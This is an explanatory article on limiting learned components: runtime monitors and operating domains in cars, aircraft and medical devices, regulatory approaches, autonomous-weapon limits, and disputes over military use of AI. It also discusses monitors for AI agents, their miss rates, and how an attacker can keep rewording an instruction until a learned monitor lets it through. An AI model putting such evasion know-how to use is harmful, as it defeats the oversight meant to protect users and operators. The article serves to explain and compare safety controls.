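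Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For office workers, Anthropic prefers fixed limits over approval requests, because an office manager cannot be expected to judge a technical command. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders and connections the user or an administrator has allowed.

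Fixed limits also cause problems. When the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, a failure at start-up made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside. Companies complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

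Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have run. He wants independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection. He is also looking for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if something misdirects them.

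## How are learned components confined in cars, aircraft and medical devices?

A learned component is a trained model inside a larger machine, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers put limits on learned components in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a mistake can kill someone within seconds. These limits apply whatever causes the mistake, much as a monthly cap limits what an office's AI assistant can spend.

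Engineers usually cannot prove that a neural network is always right, so they stop it learning before it goes into use and specify the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. They can also add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the network during use and can override it.

### Locked models

A locked model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change in use. Locking keeps test results relevant, because the version in use is the version that passed the tests. Suppose a manufacturer tests a landing aid on 3,000 independent approaches and finds no errors. The manufacturer can then be 95% confident that the error rate in similar conditions is below about one in 1,000. If the model kept learning in service, the results would soon apply to a version that no longer existed.

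Locking also helps after an accident, because investigators can run the same model again on the recorded inputs.

The disadvantage of locking a model is that it can't adapt when conditions change. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the new images may differ slightly from the training data, and a locked program that marks suspected tumours may become less accurate. The manufacturer then has to notice the decline and supply a new version.

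### Operating domains

The tests also provide little evidence about conditions they did not include, so engineers define an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system may operate. For example, a manufacturer might restrict a landing aid trained on clear daytime images to daylight and good visibility.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks for two such definitions in guidance it published in March 2024. One covers the whole system, including geography and weather. The other covers the learned component in more detail, and developers use it to choose training data and monitor the component's inputs in service. The limits may depend on each other, so a domain could set a lower top speed in rain than on a dry road.

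Some of these conditions are easier to check during use than others. An aircraft can measure its own height and speed, but it cannot easily tell whether the paint on a runway is more worn than any in the training images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domains EASA asks for, and proposes a method.

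A stated domain protects people only if something enforces it. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had not designed the system for roads with crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on there. In its 2020 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions among the contributing causes.

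### A monitor with a simple backup

Even inside its domain, a learned component can make a mistake. The Simplex architecture limits the consequences by combining a complicated controller with a simple one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts:

- The primary controller does the work well, but engineers may be unable to verify it fully. It can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot.
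- The backup controller continuously works out a safe response to the current situation.
- The monitor watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit.
- The switch hands control to the backup when the monitor detects one.

Engineers can then focus their proofs on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The primary controller can be arbitrarily bad, because the other parts take over before it can cause the harm they were built to prevent.

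In January 2009, such a limit worked with a human pilot in control. An Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. If a pilot raises an aircraft's nose too far at low speed, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the A320's flight computers limit how far the pilot can raise it. The NTSB's 2010 report found that the aircraft was slow enough in its last 150 feet of descent to activate this protection. The captain could therefore pull the control stick all the way back without risking a stall. The protection was ordinary software that relied on measurements such as the angle of the air meeting the wing.

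The classic design requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance, which rules out some controllers that work well but are hard to analyse. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with checks during use. The system always keeps a plan that it has already checked ends safely. It accepts a new command only if it can find another safe plan starting from where that command would lead. Otherwise it follows the plan it has. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

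The classic design also leaves the backup in control for good once it has taken over. In an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and doses insulin, one brief alarm would leave the patient on the cruder controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for switching back. It also retrained the neural network during use so that it would need correcting less often. The network is therefore no longer a locked model, but the safety guarantee still comes from the monitor and the backup.

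Interest in the design has grown because full verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex layer to complement testing and verification. Testing shows how the learned component fails and helps set the monitor's thresholds, while verification supplies the rules the monitor enforces.

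### When must a car start to brake?

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor and the brakes together take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car then slows by 6 m/s every second. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay and *a* is the braking rate. The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m while they slow it, a total of about 43 m. The monitor must therefore take over before the obstacle is nearer than that. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel 2 m between checks, so the threshold should be at least 45 m.

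If the monitor acts just 8 m too late, when the obstacle is 35 m away, the car will still be moving at 10 m/s when it hits.

The operating domain has to link speed and weather because stopping distance depends on both. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs about 77 m to stop from 20 m/s. To stop within the original 43 m, it would have to travel at less than 15 m/s.

An engineer could set the threshold at 77 m in all weathers, but the car would then brake for many obstacles that the network was about to avoid, and it may be hit from behind when it brakes hard for no reason. Braking is an unusually convenient backup because a stationary car is fairly safe in most places, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and an artificial pancreas cannot withhold insulin indefinitely.

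### When the monitor depends on the network

The calculation assumes that the monitor receives the correct distance to the obstacle. In many cars, a neural network estimates that distance from camera images. If the network reports twice the true distance, the monitor will not act until the obstacle is less than 22 m away, and the car will hit it at about 16 m/s. If the network never detects the obstacle, the monitor will not act.

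The proof about braking remains correct in both cases. It shows that the car will stop in time if the distance is right, but the learned component may get that distance wrong. The monitor can still correct a bad driving decision, but not a perception error that it shares with the driving system.

Several safeguards can fail to make up for poor perception, as a crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so she was then more than 100 m away, over twice the stopping distance in the example.

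But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it finally detected the danger, it waited a second before responding because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber relied on a human operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator had been looking at her phone.

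The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which might have served as an independent monitor. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, to keep the two from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

The manufacturer ran these simulations itself, but they support a simple design rule that the monitor should have its own source of information. A radar or laser sensor can measure the distance to an object without first classifying it. It will also react to objects that don't matter, such as a sign above the road, so engineers will want to filter its alarms. If the filter is another neural network trained on similar data, the monitor may lose its independence again. Even different sensors can fail from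 a common cause, such as heavy snow.

### Who may change the model after approval?

A locked model is easy to approve but goes out of date, and a model that learns in service may no longer match the version a regulator examined. Regulators have so far dealt with this mainly by controlling when a manufacturer may install a new version.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confines learned components in medical devices with predetermined change control plans. Normally, a significant change to a device needs a new application. A plan lets the FDA authorise particular changes in advance, as part of the device's first application, according to *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) by the US law firm Ropes & Gray. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined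 Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to show when a change still needs a new application.

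A plan for the tumour program might, for example, allow retraining on images from new scanners if each new version finds at least 180 of 200 known tumours in a test. The plan would not cover using the program to diagnose a different disease. The version in the hospital would stay locked until its replacement had passed the test.

The method needs as much care as the list of permitted changes. A version that really finds only 88% of tumours has about a 23% chance of passing that test by luck. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions, each on a fresh set of 200 tumours, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test. It should also compare each version with the one the FDA originally authorised, because if each version could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the device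 ten points worse.

EASA is more restrictive. Its 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes those that learn in service. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, but it leaves out reinforcement learning.

The guidance also limits where manufacturers can use learned components. Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a level based on how serious its failure could be, with A the most serious. For models that learn from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept no items at levels A or B. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, because the methods for showing that they work on new data are less mature. Designers can sometimes lower the level of individual items in an ordinary system, for instance where independent items back each other up, but EASA does not allow this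 inside a learned component for now.

EASA's concept papers are not yet general rules, but the agency applies them to some certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. In November 2025, it published its first formal rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal sets out a general framework for assistance and human-machine teamwork. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

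In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a new issue of its concept paper that extends the guidance to more autonomous systems, adding reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent. The consultation closed on 12 August. In a paper prepared for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still describes both this issue and NPA 2025-07 as proposals. It also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which the Tempe crash supports.

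The main AI-specific document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a voluntary specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends two older standards to machine learning. One covers faults, such as a broken chip, and the other covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera system that cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. The specification applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as a learned monitor.

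ISO says the technology is too varied and changes too fast for it to give detailed requirements for every use. Each manufacturer must instead argue, with evidence, that its own system is acceptably safe, and keep re-examining that argument while the cars are on the road. A manufacturer may retrain the model on data collected from those cars, and the specification then provides for revalidating, re-approving and redeploying it.

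ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026 and abandoned two preliminary projects to replace it. In October, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as the first part of a planned series of full international standards. This part will define terms and concepts.

| Document | Status | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Final guidance, August 2025 | Those in the authorised plan, made by its stated method |
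| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | No learning in service |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | None yet, as the rules are not in force |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, under revision | Retraining, followed by revalidation and re-approval |

The FDA's approach gives a manufacturer the most freedom to improve a product quickly, but it requires someone to foresee the useful changes. A plan written for new scanners does not help if the program fails on a group of patients nobody considered.

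### Why this is harder for text and code

The braking monitor works because distance and speed are measurable, the danger has a clear threshold, and physics limits how quickly the car can reach it. A backup adds further safety. A monitor for an artificial pancreas or an aircraft can use similar quantities, such as blood sugar or altitude.

Advice about mixing cleaning products has no equivalent of the 43 m line, because its danger depends on what it means and who reads it. Changing one word can make safe advice dangerous, so a monitor cannot detect the text gradually approaching a limit. Code has the same problem, because a single wrong character can make a program delete the wrong files. Refusing or saying nothing, the obvious backup, can also do harm, as when a filter blocks a nurse who is treating a poisoning.

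A monitor that checks meaning therefore usually has to be another learned model, with the same weakness as learned perception. Its error rates are high by the standards of safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail no more than 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. The automatic reviewer for Anthropic's coding agent let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's study, so it would narrowly miss the lowest level.

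The comparison is rough, because these levels also depend on how engineers built the system, not just on one test. It may also make the reviewer look more reliable than it is, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through, while obstacles on the road don't adapt to the monitor.

The method transfers well to software effects that can be measured. A monitor can track how much money an agent has spent, how many records it has deleted or how much data it has sent out, and stop the agent at a fixed limit. If an agent writes code that controls a machine, engineers can monitor the machine's speed or temperature instead of judging the code.

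Khlaaf and Myers West object more generally to treating general-purpose models as if they were certified equipment. In safety engineering, a system is acceptably safe only for a particular use in a defined environment. They compare this with how regulators approve aircraft, checking each design against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator certifies a generic vehicle for all purposes. In their view, good results on general tests cannot show that a language model is safe for a critical job.

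This is a strong objection to certifying a general model, whose users choose its tasks after release, but a weaker one to certifying a narrow product built from such a model. A company could use a language model to turn doctors' notes into billing codes, restrict its output to a fixed list and send unclear notes to a clerk. That product would have an operating domain and a measurable error rate. Another company that used the same model to write discharge letters would need its own evidence.

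## Can weapons that use machine learning be confined?

A weapon with a learned component can have an operating domain, just as a car can, but an enemy will try to push it outside that domain. It may also lack a safe backup. For example, an air-defence system that holds its fire may let a missile through.

The US defence department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon doesn't have to use machine learning. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) points out that the Aegis system on US warships and the Patriot air-defence system have long had modes with different degrees of autonomy. Machine learning lets a weapon recognise less distinctive targets, such as tanks in camera images, but engineers cannot list the rules it uses to recognise them.

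### Limits on a single weapon

Suppose an army has a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them. The army could place six kinds of limit on it.

| Limit | Example | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Armoured vehicles only, never people | The learned recogniser |
| Area | A box of 5 km² | Navigation, which an enemy can disrupt |
| Duration | The drone disarms itself after 20 minutes | A clock on board |
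| Number of engagements | One attack | A counter, or a single warhead |
| Human approval | An operator confirms each target | A working link, and time to judge |
| Abort link | An operator can call off an attack | A working link |

The clock and the counter work no matter how badly the drone recognises vehicles, but a limit on target type depends on how accurately it recognises them. If the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, a rule against attacking tractors will not stop it from attacking that tractor.

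Human approval can also become a formality when the person approving has little time to look for a reason to refuse. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence sources who said that officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system named Lavender proposed in Gaza. Israel's military denied that such a system identified targets for it, and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

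### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks emphasises that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The article also argues that the phrase "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous human supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack, and that the important judgement comes when someone authorises the use of force.

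Under the current directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within limits on time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited only time. Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. But the current directive gives no figures, so a commander who intended a long search over a large area could still satisfy this clause.

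The 2023 text, however, drops the 2012 rule on lost communications. That rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and lost contact, it had to be unable to choose new targets itself. The 2023 text still lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, and any weapon with an autonomous mode normally needs a senior review. A drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails would therefore usually need special approval, but the directive no longer addresses that case directly.

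Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first operational use. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

The directive also requires proof that the military can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Quick updates help against an enemy who changes tactics every month, but they remove the advantage of a locked model, so the directive calls for further testing after changes.

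The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials could request a waiver, but it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of them can request one. The waiver clause no longer exempts the legal review, although another part of the directive still requires that review.

The 2023 text remained in place through 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described it in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the text to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The limits in the 2023 text may therefore be out of date. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the definitions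 rather than replacing them, because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

Other changes in 2026 point towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and says that warfare may come to require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Around the start of October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the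 next steps in setting it up.

### How a smaller area reduces wrongful attacks

Limiting the area the drone searches can reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks. Suppose the drone searches 50 km² and examines 100 objects that are not targets, such as tractors, vans and sheds. If it mistakes 0.5% of these for armoured vehicles and attacks them, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 100 × 0.005, or 0.5. If the army restricts the drone to a tenth of the area and the objects are evenly spread, it will examine ten of them, and the expected number falls to 0.05.

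| Area | Non-targets examined | Expected wrongful attacks at a 0.5% error rate | Chance of at least one | Expected wrongful attacks at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 5 |
| 5 km² | 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 |

The smaller area gives the army this tenfold reduction without any improvement to the recogniser. However, if the true error rate is 5% instead of 0.5%, the expected number of wrongful attacks is back to 0.5 even in the smaller area. A drone with a single warhead can make at most one wrongful attack at either rate, so a limit on engagements is most valuable when the recogniser is much worse in use than it was in tests.

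Operating for longer has the same effect as covering a larger area if new objects keep arriving. A drone that watches a road junction for four hours may examine four times as many vehicles as one that watches for an hour.

The share of wrongful attacks also depends on how many real targets are present. If the 50 km² contain five armoured vehicles, and the drone finds 90% of them and has enough munitions, it will make on average 4.5 correct attacks and 0.5 wrongful ones, so one attack in ten will be wrongful. If the armoured vehicles have driven away, the same drone with the same error rate will make only wrongful attacks. An army therefore needs recent information about an area as well as a boundary around it.

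Limits on each weapon do not limit the total number of wrongful attacks. If an army launches 1,000 drones, each confined to its own 5 km² and examining ten non-targets there, the expected number is 50.

### Why the error rate may not hold

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, testers would need the recogniser to classify about 600 independent non-target objects without a mistake. The result would apply only to similar objects in similar conditions. Snow, smoke, an unfamiliar make of farm machinery or roads full of war-damaged vehicles could change the rate. If a general moves the drones to another region, the recogniser may not have been tested there.

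Errors may also occur together. If all 1,000 drones use the same model, an object that confuses one will probably confuse the others. This clustering does not change the average number of wrongful attacks, but an army may see none for weeks and then dozens in a day when a new kind of civilian vehicle appears.

An enemy can deliberately act in ways that a weapon's training did not include. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a US test of a robot that had learned to recognise people from observing marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded by moving or covering themselves in ways that were absent from its training, although a person would have spotted them easily.

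An enemy can also make a weapon less effective after it has performed well in combat. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, had hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. After six weeks, he said, Russian electronic warfare had reduced the rate to 6%. Excalibur relies on satellite navigation rather than a learned recogniser, so its decline is not evidence of how such a recogniser would fare, but it does show how quickly a measured success rate can become outdated in war.

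The directive recognises the problem. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticised the 2023 version, notes that the definition of failure in that version repeats a long list of possible causes from the 2012 text, including jamming, false signals and decoys. The 2023 definition adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A clause like this is hard to avoid, because a weapon would make no wrongful attacks if it never fired. But the public text does not specify an acceptable level, so an outsider cannot tell whether 0.05 expected wrongful attacks per mission would pass.

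### A link for the veto, and reasons to cut it

A radio link lets an operator see what the drone has found and call off an attack. If operators caught 80% of the errors in the 50 km² example, the expected number of wrongful attacks would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

But an enemy can jam the link and trace the transmissions to find the operator. If jamming breaks the link on 60 missions out of 100, a drone that turns back whenever it loses contact will complete at most 40. The safer the army makes the drone's response to a lost signal, the more the enemy gains by jamming the link. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let the drone's onboard computer make decisions.

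Ukraine provides the best evidence of this pressure. In a 2025 report on Ukraine's use of AI for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are wartime estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial. If they are roughly right, an army that needed about seven drones for each hit would now need one or two.

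In the usual arrangement she described, an operator still chose the target and the drone steered itself over the last stretch, where jamming is often heaviest. The drone's autonomy is limited because a person has decided to attack, but the operator may no longer be able to call off the attack if a civilian car drives into view.

The next step would be a drone that also chooses the target. Bondar found that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in regular use in Ukraine when she wrote. Interest has grown since then. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about a former Ukrainian defence minister launching a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots.

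Armies can avoid this step despite jamming. Since 2024, both armies have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands without a radio signal to jam or trace. The cable limits the drone's range and load, and it can snag, but the operator keeps the veto. An army can also set limits that work without a link. In the example, the smaller area reduces wrongful attacks by more than the operator's veto does, and it still works under jamming as long as the drone can determine its position.

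The same problem is larger at longer distances, because a ship thousands of kilometres away cannot be connected by cable. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

### General-purpose models outside the weapon

Many of the limits described so far apply to a weapon, but a general-purpose model may be used long before anyone launches a weapon. It could summarise intercepted messages, rank possible targets or suggest which unit should attack. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a language model that helps a commander draw up a list of targets may fall outside it, even though a one-word answer from such a model can lead to a strike. The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover agents like those that broke into real companies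 during tests in 2026.

Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to certifying a general-purpose model applies especially to weapons. They argue that military systems should meet the assurance standards engineers use for safety-critical equipment, and that AI companies have replaced these with weaker, vaguer ideas of safety. In their view, competition with other countries is a poor reason to accept more risk, because an unreliable or insecure system also harms the country that uses it.

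A military planner could answer that staff officers make mistakes too, and that a model only needs to do better than they do. This is a reasonable standard for drafting a supply plan, where a person can find and correct an error. To apply it to targeting, an army would have to measure the error rates of both the officers and the model on the same task, in conditions like those of the war in question. It would also have to count the cases in which officers trust a wrong recommendation that they would not have reached themselves.

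*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025) warns that weapons that use modern AI to choose targets or make battlefield decisions can behave unreliably in unfamiliar conditions, cause unplanned escalation and weaken human oversight. Existing rules put these weapons in the same category as older autonomous weapons. The paper proposes defining them by how they behave and the particular risks this creates, and calls for AI researchers to take part at every stage of regulation.

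This approach would separate a missile that homes in on a hot engine from one that uses a learned model to decide what looks hostile. The distinction is useful because engineers can analyse the first much more fully. But behaviour is harder to inspect than hardware, since two physically identical drones may run different software, and an army can replace that software in minutes.

### The dispute over Anthropic's conditions

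In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

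Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule such weapons out for the future. Like Khlaaf and Myers West's, his argument concerns what a model can be trusted to do rather than whether the use would be legal. The Pentagon's position also has some merit, because a supplier that can decide which lawful operations its product may support has an unelected say in military policy.

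The government responded by trying to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a C4ISRNET headline.

The June memorandum extended the government's position to other suppliers. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, says that contracts must prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems that the national security agencies use. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that military AI should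 be "robust, steerable, controllable". Under these terms, the government holds the controls and treats a developer's ability to switch the system off as a danger.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in February and offered a technical limit. The company said the military would use its models only through the cloud and not on equipment in the field, where they might run an autonomous weapon. It also said it would keep running its own safety software and keep its security-cleared staff involved.

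Under a cloud-only rule, unreliable communications help confine a model, because a model in a data centre cannot guide a drone whose link has failed. The drone would need another model on board to choose targets by itself. But while the link works, the model in the data centre can still select a target and send its coordinates to a weapon. The rule limits where the model runs but does not specify how much influence it may have over an attack.

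### Can a developer monitor a classified system?

Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. This isolation protects military secrets and would make it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach outside systems. It also normally prevents the developer from seeing what the model does.

Anthropic confirmed this in March, during its court case. Responding to the claim that it could sabotage a military operation, the company said it could not see what military users typed, and could not disable Claude or change its behaviour once it was running on the government's systems. This was a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but it also meant that Anthropic could not check whether users respected its conditions.

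Monitoring also matters for ordinary faults. Anthropic found its 2026 security incidents by reviewing old transcripts, which a company cannot do without access to them.

The government could do the monitoring itself. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules from September 2026 for AI tools that help military programmers. The supplier must guarantee that it will not share users' prompts or train public models on them, and must let designated authorities audit and monitor the service. These rules do not cover weapons, but they suggest how the Pentagon divides the work. But the developer usually knows most about its model's faults. Cleared staff from the developer, as in OpenAI's agreement, would keep some of that knowledge inside the barrier, if they can see enough and report what they find.

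### A ban, binding limits or national review

Supporters of a ban argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes, because it cannot understand what it is doing and nobody can hold it responsible. A ban also avoids arguments about error rates. The main difficulty is deciding what to ban. A rule against every autonomous weapon would include systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react, and many governments would refuse to give those up.

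The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, therefore wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC's 2021 position called for limits on target types, area, duration and scale, and for people to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in time. These are largely the limits in the drone example, so engineers already know how to build several of them. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, since governments would have to agree on how much testing makes a learned recogniser predictable.

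Governments that prefer national review argue that the existing laws of war already apply to every weapon. They add that national rules can change as quickly as the technology, and that a country that obeys a treaty may lose to one that secretly breaks it. An inspector could count missiles but could hardly confirm that a drone's software will still require human approval after the inspection.

Speed is also the main weakness of national review, because a government can remove a limit as easily as it added one. The US dropped its rule on lost communications between 2012 and 2023, and the 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days to revise the whole directive. A treaty would make such changes harder, but only for the countries that joined it.

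The UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 left the question open. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Russia obstructed stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, despite its own strong reasons to automate.

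The states agreed instead that a group of experts would spend two years developing an international instrument. Anews reports that the group can recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called in October for negotiations on an instrument. According to LB.ua, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate sets no clear path to a binding agreement after 13 years of discussion.

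The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without consensus, as governments did for landmines in 1997. They would probably get stricter rules that way, but the United States and Russia have never joined the landmine treaty and might well stay out of this one too.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed states have found it easier to make commitments about their most dangerous weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

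These statements are not treaties, and no inspector checks compliance. Governments give up little by making them, because leaders already want to keep this decision for themselves and do not need to make it thousands of times a day. A front-line army that wants to use many drones despite jamming gives up much more by promising human approval.

A promise about the launch decision also does not necessarily restrict the information used to make it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A warning system that uses machine learning might produce a more convincing false alarm, and its operators would need a separate source of information to recognise it in the few minutes available.
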